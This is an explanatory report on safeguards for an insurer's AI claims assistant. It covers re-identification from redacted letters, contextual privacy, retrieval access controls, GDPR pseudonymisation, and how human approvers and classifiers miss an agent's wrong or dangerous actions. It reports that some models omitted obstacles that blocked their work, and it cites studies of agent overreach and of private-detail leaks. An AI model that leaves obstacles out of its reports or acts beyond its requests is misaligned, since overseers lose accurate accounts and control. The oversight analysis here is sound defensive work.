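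An attacker can limit errors by naming only the people who are easiest to identify. In a test on split Reddit histories, researchers calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its matches correct. A low average risk therefore doesn't protect people who are unusually easy to identify.

The 67% success rate is a poor estimate of how often the writers of claims letters could be identified. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their names, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than most. Many people also write far more on a forum than a customer does in a one-page letter.

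Evidence from other kinds of redacted text is mixed. Lermen and colleagues cite one study in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court rulings. They cite another in which commercial filters left enough detail in medical records and chatbot conversations for someone with background knowledge to infer sensitive facts. Maier (2026), whose team tested fifteen detectors, reports in *The Text Beside the Image* that replacing identifiers in clinical notes has become "very safe" when enough detectors work together, although he qualifies that conclusion.

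For the insurer, the recipient's background knowledge matters more than any web search. The flooring firm laid Joan Pratt's floor and has her invoice, so it will know who "the customer" is in a letter about that invoice. If the letter also mentions a broken wrist, the firm will know the injury is hers even with her name removed, so the insurer has to remove the mention of the injury too.

### A condition inferred from a prescription

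A customer can disclose an illness without naming it:

```
The water also soaked a new box of levodopa that I keep under the sink. Can I claim for it?
```

Doctors prescribe levodopa mainly for Parkinson's disease. A filter for illness names would find nothing here, but a language model could easily infer the disease from the drug. If the insurer asked its assistant to summarise the claim, the assistant might write "customer has Parkinson's" in the file, where later readers would take it as fact. The inference could also be wrong, because the drug has other uses and the box might belong to her husband.

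Adding drug names to the filter would catch this letter but miss one from a customer whose hands "shake too much to hold a paintbrush". Models are good at inferring personal details from such remarks. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier system, AutoProfiler, in which four agents extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy. The insurer could instead tell the assistant to record only what the claim needs, which here is the price of the box, and check the summary for health details before saving it.

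### Answers that add up

Suppose the flooring firm needs to come back to varnish the boards, and the assistant answers its questions in three letters:

```
12 November: The customer is out every Tuesday until March.

19 November: You can leave the samples with her driver, who waits outside St Anne's on Tuesdays.

26 November: Please avoid strong-smelling varnish this winter.
```

If St Anne's is a cancer hospital, the firm can guess why she goes there. A filter that checks each letter separately would probably pass all three, just as a payment limit that ignores earlier payments passes nine payments of £480.

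Lermen and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from extra details. They tried to match Reddit users' posts about films in a general forum to the same users' posts in more specialised ones, using only the films and the users' opinions of them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The insurer could therefore check each new letter together with everything it has already sent to the same recipient. This would catch the third letter to the flooring firm, but it would not help if the firm exchanged information with Joan Pratt's plumber.

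### The right letter to the wrong person

A letter can contain only correct and suitable information and still cause a leak:

```
Dear Mrs Pratt,

We have approved £4,200 for your kitchen floor. We were sorry to hear about your wrist and hope it heals soon.
```

If the assistant sends this to the flooring firm, it discloses her injury to a third party, but nobody has reason to complain if it sends the same words to Joan Pratt.

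The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains the difference. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it passes between them. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about her wrist, but not to tell her employer.

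| Recipient | Purpose | Should the letter mention the wrist? |
|---|---|---|
| Joan Pratt | Answer her letter | Yes |
| Flooring firm | Confirm an invoice | No |
| Flooring firm | Arrange help with lifting, at her request | Only what she has agreed to |

The insurer's ban on sending health details to third parties is a rough version of this idea. It works for the invoice, but it would also stop the insurer from passing on a message that Joan Pratt wanted the fitters to have.

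A filter that receives only the text cannot apply contextual integrity, however accurate it is. It treats identical letters identically, so it will either remove the mention of the wrist from Joan Pratt's own letter or leave it in the flooring firm's copy. The filter also needs the recipient and the purpose, which the insurer's software should supply from its own records. A simple check could then compare the address on the letter with the address of the person it greets.

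Language models can take the recipient into account, but not reliably. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues gave models invented profiles with more than 100 personal details each, and tasks for which only some of those details were appropriate. The share of details that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model revealed different details each time. Prompts that stressed privacy did not solve the problem, since models tended to share everything or nothing. Newer models may do better.

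### Checking access before the model reads

The insurer can avoid much of this difficulty by controlling what the model receives. When an employee files a document, software labels it with a claim number and a type, such as "invoice" or "medical". Each task has a list of the types it needs:

```
task:        confirm invoice with flooring firm
claim:       Joan Pratt, kitchen floor
may read:    invoices
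```

When the assistant searches for documents, the retrieval software discards everything outside the list before searching the rest. The hospital letter never reaches the model, which therefore can't quote it, hint at it or draw conclusions from it. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising "can't lift anything until March" as a health detail.

The check depends on accurate labels. If Joan Pratt wrote "sorry for the delay, broken wrist" across the invoice, the check would let the note through with the invoice. The insurer must also start the task with a fresh prompt, because an assistant that has just read the hospital letter for another purpose may still have it in its prompt when it writes to the flooring firm.

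Many companies have large stores of documents without such labels. *CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a firewall for systems that retrieve documents and add them to a model's prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). In its example, a hospital's chatbot should refuse a doctor's request for detailed income figures, because doctors may see patient records but not financial ones.

ControlNET tries to detect such requests from the model's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each role, the system stores the activations from earlier legitimate queries. It then measures how far a new query is from each of them and adds up the squared distances:

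score = ‖a − a₁‖² + ‖a − a₂‖² + … + ‖a − aₙ‖²

Here *a* stands for the new query's activations, and *a₁* to *aₙ* for the stored ones. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a doctor's past queries gave (1, 1) and (2, 1). A new query at (1, 2) scores 1 + 2 = 3, while one at (6, 5) scores 41 + 32 = 73. With a threshold of 10, the system accepts the first new query and flags the second. In practice, a small trained classifier sets the threshold. When the system flags a query, another network adjusts the activations to steer the model away from a harmful answer.

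Yao and colleagues tested the system on three small open models. To test access between roles, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 hospital examples covering medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and human-resources managers. They report an AUROC above 0.909 for detecting risks, where AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad query higher than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

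A score of 0.909 is good for a statistical detector but weak for an access rule. The detector would rank about one pair in eleven wrongly, whereas a permission list with correct labels makes no such mistakes. The method also suits some boundaries better than others. A question about revenue differs clearly from a doctor's usual questions. But if a claims employee looks up a neighbour's file out of curiosity, the query will look like the employee's ordinary work, and only a record of who is handling which claim can expose it.

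ControlNET also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a closed model don't have. The insurer should use a permission list wherever it has labels and might add a detector like ControlNET for old, unsorted documents.

### When coded data is still personal data

The GDPR distinguishes between pseudonymised and anonymous data. Data is pseudonymised if nobody can link it to a person without extra information, which the organisation keeps separately and protects. A letter with placeholders is pseudonymised because the insurer keeps the table that links PERSON_1 to Joan Pratt. Data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anybody is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

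On 4 September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, the EU's highest court addressed a long-running dispute over whether pseudonymised data is also personal data for a company that receives it without the table. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and datenschutz notizen notes that only the SRB could link the codes back to the people. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

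According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. It may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people. But the court assessed the duty to inform people from the position of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about the transfer to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court also held that a personal opinion relates to its author, without any need to examine its content or effects.

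The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way. If an insurer in the EU sends filtered letters to a model provider, the letters remain personal data for the insurer, which must tell customers which companies, or at least what kinds of company, receive their data. The letters may not be personal data for the provider. The flooring firm could not claim the same, because it can identify Joan Pratt from the invoice. Her own insurer is in the UK, where EU rulings no longer bind the courts, but according to Mondaq this ruling is closer to the approach the UK regulator already takes.

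The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, is rewriting its advice to match. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft, on which it invited comments until 30 October 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. PPC Land (2026) reports that the draft also adds re-identification by inference to the test that regulators have used since 2014. This could matter a great deal for letters like the harpist's, because if an agent can search for a writer's name for a few dollars, it is harder to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try.

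In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have amended the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the amendment, data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected. IAPP reports that they believe a definition should set out what personal data is rather than what it is not.

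The EU's member states also rejected the new definition. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September draft that left the general definition unchanged but treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

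None of this is law yet. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two sides reach a deal, companies in the EU must work with the existing definition and the court's interpretation of it.

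## Whether human approvers catch wrong payments

After a hard frost, the insurer's assistant might send 400 payouts a day for sign-off. Checking each one for two minutes would take over 13 hours, while a single approver working an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds per request. If one request in 200 is wrong, the approver has to find two errors among 398 correct requests.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

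When errors are rare, most warning signs are false alarms. Suppose something looks odd in 80% of wrong requests and 5% of correct ones, perhaps because the account is new or the amount is a round number. On the busy day, the approver can expect about 1.6 odd-looking requests that are wrong and 19.9 that are correct:

chance that an odd-looking request is wrong = 1.6 / (1.6 + 19.9) ≈ 7%

An approver who investigates every odd request will find nothing wrong with more than 90% of them, and may stop investigating. If half of all requests were wrong, 94% of the odd ones would be wrong.

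People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites studies by Wolfe and colleagues that reported the effect in visual searches (2005) and in newly trained airport screeners (2013). *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) lists fraud among the rare events that people may miss for this reason, although its experiment used medical images.

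Automation bias can also keep approvers from catching wrong payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the system didn't flag (errors of omission). An approver might approve a payment to a fraudster because the assistant recommended it, or overlook a duplicate invoice because the assistant didn't flag it.

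Approval fatigue builds up with repetition, whereas automation bias can affect even the first decision of the day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that after approving many of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

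### What controlled studies have found

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested screens much like the insurer's. They asked 80 volunteers, each using one of four screens, to approve or refuse an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half of the 960 requests broke a restriction the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

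| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

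Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the facts may have helped further, but the difference between the two screens with the most information could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, so they had good reason to be suspicious. If the insurer's approvers refused requests at the rates measured with the best screen, they would stop about 1.5 of the day's two wrong payouts but also refuse about 56 correct ones. They would probably learn to refuse less often, and then miss more errors.

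Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click through prompts quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner.

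The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of most prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of this overreach.

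Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors shown a wrong AI label answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. Participants without AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

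Professionals may catch more errors when the task matches their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with little stake in the result. A trained claims employee who is accountable for bad payouts may therefore catch far more than 13.6% of errors.

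### What acceptance rates reveal

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Its earlier figure was 93%, which Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites as evidence that oversight isn't working.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If one payout in 200 is wrong, a perfect approver accepts 99.5% of requests, while one who never reads them accepts 100%. An approver who accepted 97% of the insurer's 400 requests would refuse 12, and at least ten of the refused payouts would be correct.

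Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some users may also supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

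*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. An insurer can prevent its approvers from turning off sign-off, but an approver who approves every request without checking it has much the same effect.

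### How far the evidence applies to payments

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test finance staff as they approve an AI agent's payments. The closest is *Better Bill GPT* (2025), which compared language models with human reviewers of legal invoices. The models did better overall, even though human discretion improved accuracy by an average of 6%. But an employee who can find a mistake in an invoice may still miss it after an assistant has recommended payment.

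Better information probably helps payment approvers too, because they can't notice a wrong account number that isn't on the screen. It is less certain that the prevalence effect carries over, since searching an image differs from comparing an invoice with a claim. The percentages don't carry over, because how often coding testers refuse a dangerous command is a poor guide to how often claims employees would notice a changed bank account.

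### When approvers rely on the assistant's account

Suppose the flooring firm's invoice won't open, so the assistant takes the £4,200 figure from Joan Pratt's email. It then writes to the approver, "The payout matches the cost of the new floor." The approver, who hasn't read the invoice either, will probably assume that the assistant has.

Current models sometimes leave out such problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the summary that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

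The insurer could tell its assistant to report every obstacle, but the approver would still depend on the assistant to comply. Having other software record what happened is safer. Hossain and colleagues designed a recorder that captures the agent's tool calls and their effects without using the agent's own description. With such a recorder, the approver's screen could show "Invoice: file failed to open."

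The recorder also tracks where information came from. If a new account number came from a fraudster's email after the call-back, the screen could show this beside the number. When the record is incomplete, the system returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe, and the insurer should hold the payout.

This approach can also fail when the monitor misses a violation, because the reviewer then gets no warning. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Long chains of events are also hard to explain in one statement. When a violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the linked screen, the same number as with the ordinary log.

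### Measuring approvers with planted errors

An insurer can test how well its approvers catch errors by planting requests that it knows are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with software that blocks the planted action before it takes effect. It also suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject requests. If people approve requests without really checking them, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the company's policy gives it.

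For the insurer, the gateway would mark each planted request in a way that approvers can't see, and refuse to pay it whatever they decide. Suppose approvers catch 38 of 50 planted errors, or 76%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because 50 is a small sample. One common way to calculate a 95% interval is the Wilson formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share caught (0.76), *n* is the number of planted errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 63% to 86%. If approvers had caught 152 of 200 errors, the share would still be 76%, but the interval would narrow to about 70% to 81%.

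An average can hide a serious weakness:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Amount differs from the invoice | 19 of 20 |
| Insurer has already paid the invoice | 14 of 15 |
| Account differs from the one confirmed by phone | 5 of 15 |

These approvers also catch 38 of 50 wrong payments, but they miss two in three changed account numbers, the error a fraudster is most likely to exploit. The insurer should fix that first, for example by having the gateway compare the two account numbers.

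The insurer must also plant the errors slowly. If it added all 50 on one day, more than one request in nine would be wrong, and approvers might become unusually careful. Planting one a day would take ten working weeks. Even then, approvers would face three errors a day instead of the usual two, so the test may slightly overstate how well they normally do.

The insurer may not need to know exactly what share of errors approvers catch to decide whether sign-off is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check cost £4 and a £4,200 payout to a new account had a one in 100 chance of being wrong. On average, the check saves £42 times the share of errors caught, so it covers its cost if approvers catch about one error in ten. It saves about £26 if they catch 63%, the bottom of the interval. If they catch only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, it saves £2.10, which is less than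 it costs.

### What a second approver adds

A payout above £10,000 needs two approvers. If each catches 76% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss about 6%:

share caught by at least one = 1 − 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 94%

Both approvers may read the same misleading summary. Suppose that in 10 of 50 wrong requests, the summary hides the only clue, so neither approver can catch the error. Each approver catches 95% of the other 40, which is 38 of 50, or 76%. Together they catch nearly all of the 40, so the second approver raises the share caught from 76% to about 80%. It would have risen to 94% if the two approvers' misses were independent across all 50 requests.

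In Anthropic's test, the dangerous commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. Judging by the published counts, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, or 5%, compared with their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. Combining the classifier with the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

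The insurer could have one approver check the amount against the invoice and the other check the account against the call-back record, so that neither relies on the assistant's summary. But only one person would then check each fact, so a careless approver could still let an error through. For the largest payouts, both approvers should open the original records and decide separately.

### Reviewing fewer, riskier requests

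Suppose the insurer can pick out 40 of the 400 daily requests for closer checking, and these 40 contain, on average, 1.6 of the day's two errors. One in 25 of them is then wrong, and an approver could check all 40 in under seven hours, at ten minutes each. If the approver catches 76% of the errors in this group, the insurer stops 1.2 wrong payouts a day. An approver who rushes through all 400 requests and catches 30% of the errors stops 0.6.

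The gain depends on choosing the right 40 requests to review. The 360 that nobody reviews still contain an error every two or three days, so the insurer should check a random sample of them to find out whether its risk rules are missing something, as the low-risk exemption for Wikipedia translations did.

Companies have had more success reducing the number of approval requests than ranking them by risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 review, reports that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage it can do. The insurer's £500 limit has a similar purpose. The review found no deployed product that chose which actions to send for approval based on risk.

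Anthropic's auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026, does something similar. Its classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and they should review large payouts too.

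Fewer approval requests don't guarantee closer attention. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for people who were asked about every action, but about 60% of the overreach went through, compared with 40%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach themselves. The groups differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have been the cause. Still, an insurer would do better to select payouts for human approval by their individual risk than by category.

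### Checking the source records

An approver who opens the invoice has a much better chance of noticing a wrong amount. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI models reviewed AI-written summaries of company accounts. All 20 reviews that looked up the line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, but almost every review checked either nothing or everything. The test didn't include people, but it suggests the insurer should concentrate on getting approvers to open the invoice.

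Approvers should catch more wrong payments if checking is easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The insurer could display the invoice beside the payment details so that the approver doesn't have to search for it in another program.

Approvers could also reach their own answer before they see the assistant's. For example, the screen could hide the assistant's figure until they type the amount from the invoice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. But the research comes from other kinds of work, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) does not assume that the benefit carries over unchanged to accountants. It warns that compulsory checks can waste scarce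 time, become a formality, or make people more attached to an initial mistake.

A required reason has the same weakness, because an approver can type "OK" 400 times. A specific question, such as "Which document confirms the amount?", is harder to answer without checking the documents. The form should require as much input for an approval as for a refusal. If only refusals need an explanation, approving is easier, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that more errors will get through.

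### Limiting how much each person reviews

If each approver handles no more than 100 requests a day, the insurer needs four approvers for its 400 requests, and each spends about three hours and twenty minutes a day reviewing. This should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Errors would also be just as rare among the requests, so each approver would see a real one only every other day.

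Feedback on planted errors might help approvers catch more wrong payments. Epping and Caplin studied people looking for blasts, a type of immature blood cell, in medical images. The share of images containing blasts stayed at 20%, but the researchers varied how often blasts appeared in the known cases used for feedback. People missed fewer blasts when the feedback cases were balanced between images with and without them. The insurer could try this in short daily practice sessions where half the requests are wrong, and keep the hidden tests in the live queue to measure whether approvers improve.

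## Whether the running system matches the policy registry

An approver can review only the payouts that the gateway holds. If the gateway applies an out-of-date limit, some payouts that need approval will never reach the approver. A policy registry can expose this mismatch, but only if someone keeps comparing it with the running system.

### An entry for the £500 rule

To make that comparison, a tester has to know what should happen to a payout of £501 and where to find the code that decides it. A sentence in a policy manual isn't enough. The insurer's registry entry might look like this:

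| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The assistant may pay out up to £500 in total on a claim without sign-off. Above that, one approver must sign off first |
| Version | 2.0, in force since 1 September 2026 |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Legal basis | No law sets the amount. The limit helps the insurer meet the FCA's Principle 3, on management and control |
| Executable form | `hold if paidOnClaim + amount > 500 and approvals < 1`, file fingerprint 7c4e19 |
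| Place of enforcement | Payment gateway, on every tool call that moves money |
| Test cases (known accounts) | £500: allow. £501: hold. £480 after an earlier £480: hold. £4,200 with sign-off: allow. Payment records offline: hold. £600 for a burst pipe: allow until the exception expires, then hold |
| Versions tested | Model release 8, system prompt 14, gateway 3.2 |
| Last evidence | 30 November 2026: software checked all 6,120 payouts in November and found none without a required sign-off |
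| Exceptions | Burst-pipe claims after the frost: limit of £750, approved by the finance director, expires at 6 pm on 12 December 2026 |

Version 1 limited each payment instead of the total, so it would have allowed the nine payments of £480 to Joan Pratt. The insurer keeps the old version and its dates for auditors.

The owner can see from the legal basis how freely the insurer can change the rule. The head of claims could propose a £400 limit at any time, but should ask a lawyer before changing a rule that exists because of data protection law.

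Software can recompute the fingerprint every hour from the file on the gateway and raise an alert if it differs from the one in the registry. This catches anyone who edits the live rule without updating the entry. It won't catch a limit that someone mistyped before registering the file, but the test cases should.

Recording the model and the prompt is useful even though the gateway applies the limit whichever model the assistant uses, because a new model may request payments differently. For example, it might start sending part of a settlement as a "goodwill refund", through a tool that nobody connected to the £500 rule.

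The finance director approved the exception, so the rule's owner can't relax it alone. The gateway should also enforce the expiry date itself. If an employee had to remove the exception after the frost and forgot, the £750 limit would remain in force, though nobody had adopted it as the insurer's new limit.

### Published formats

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file format for such entries. A card's ten sections cover, among other things, the system's scope, applicable policies, rules, logs, targets and the procedure for changing the card. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, the object of that action and a condition, and its result is "allow", "deny" or "require escalation", which sends the request to a person. A validator program rejects a card that lacks a required section, expires before it starts, or requires logs to be kept for less time than the gap between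 reviews. A company can set up its release software to block any agent whose card fails.

A card that passes these checks is complete, but its rules can still leave gaps. Mavračić's example for a bank's payments agent allows payments of up to £2,000 to known payees if the risk scores are low, and requires a person to approve first payments of £1,000 or more. Joan Pratt's £4,200 would therefore need approval. But none of the three rules printed in the paper covers a payment of £300 to a new payee or £3,000 to a known one, so the outcome would depend on another rule or the software's default. A payment of £1,500 to a known payee from an unexpected location matches both the "allow" rule and the "require escalation" rule. An analysis tool like Cedar's could find such gaps and overlaps before they affect a customer.

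Every exception on a card needs an approver, a reason and a time limit. In a medical example, an exception for remote clinics lasts 12 hours, written as "12h". The validator's pattern would also accept "100y", so a person still has to check that the time limit is reasonable.

The bank's card sets a target of no more than 1% of payment attempts breaking the policy over 30 days. For the insurer's 6,120 payouts in November, that would allow about 61 violations, far too many for a limit that code can enforce exactly. For some events, such as a payment to someone under sanctions or an override without two people's approval, a single case triggers an immediate review. The insurer should treat a payout above £500 without sign-off the same way.

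Mavračić also wants the agent to read its own card and check its actions against the card. That may help the agent plan, but a rule that only the agent applies is no stronger than a line in its system prompt. The gateway also has to enforce the card, and the card format supports this.

Large UK banks already keep a related list of their models. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected certain banks, building societies and investment firms to follow SS1/23, its statement on managing model risk. Its five principles cover model identification and risk classification, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* advises firms to list every model, including vendor models and general-purpose language models. It also notes that SS1/23 predates the widespread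 use of generative AI and doesn't address all of the technology's risks.

SS1/23 doesn't bind the insurer, and the FCA has no direct equivalent, although Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA expects similar rigour under its existing rules. The insurer would still benefit from a model inventory that lists the claims assistant's model, the privacy filter and any judging model, and links each to the rules that depend on it. When a supplier replaces the privacy filter, the insurer could then look up which rules to test again.

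### How the system and the registry come apart

| Mismatch | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that nobody enforces | The registry bans health details in letters to third parties, but nothing checks those letters | Look for rules with no place of enforcement or no recent evidence |
| A check that no rule explains | The gateway holds every payout to one small bank, and nobody remembers why | List the checks in the live system and look up the rule for each |
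| A channel that skips the check | An older refund tool sends money without using the gateway | Compare the bank's list of payments with the gateway's log |
| A rule that practice has overtaken | Employees confirm new accounts by text message, although the rule requires a phone call | Read a sample of records and ask the employees |

Someone may have added an unexplained check after a fraud, so deleting it could be risky even if it delays honest customers. The insurer could instead give it an owner and an expiry date, and remove it only if the owner can't find a reason to keep it.

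A company may have to honour what its system tells a customer even if its written rule is different. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out refunds for trips already taken. Moffatt paid full price and applied afterwards, but the airline refused the reduction.

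In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but if the assistant wrongly told Joan Pratt that her policy covered gradual leaks, the insurer could not safely assume that the correct wording in its registry would protect it.

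It is hard to tell from outside a company whether its safeguards cover every channel. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three on questions about voting. Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the study through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit behind the study said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from the website and found them similar.

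If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards don't explain the errors. The exchange still matters to the insurer, which probably also reaches its model through a developer interface. The insurer can't assume that a protection on a provider's consumer website also applies to its own assistant. It should run the same tests through every channel that customers and employees use, and record the results for each channel separately.

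### Turning rules into tests

A tester can work out the important test cases for a payment limit directly from the rule. The ban on health details needs many more test cases, because a letter can reveal an injury in many different ways.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate tests of this kind and check whether AI companies' models follow the companies' own published rules. For each rule, the generating model first proposed situations in which the rule might matter. For a rule about being "rationally optimistic", one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The model then wrote prompts for each situation and rated how well they tested the rule. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand.

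Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts. A judge model read the rule and each answer and decided whether the answer complied. In the main comparison, the judge came from the same company as the model being judged, on the grounds that a company's models should at least satisfy its own judge. The average scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

These figures are a poor estimate of how often the models broke rules in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers. The rules used for Google came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so they may not describe what Google wanted from Gemini. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The study is stronger evidence that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, even when the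 same company wrote the rule and trained the model.

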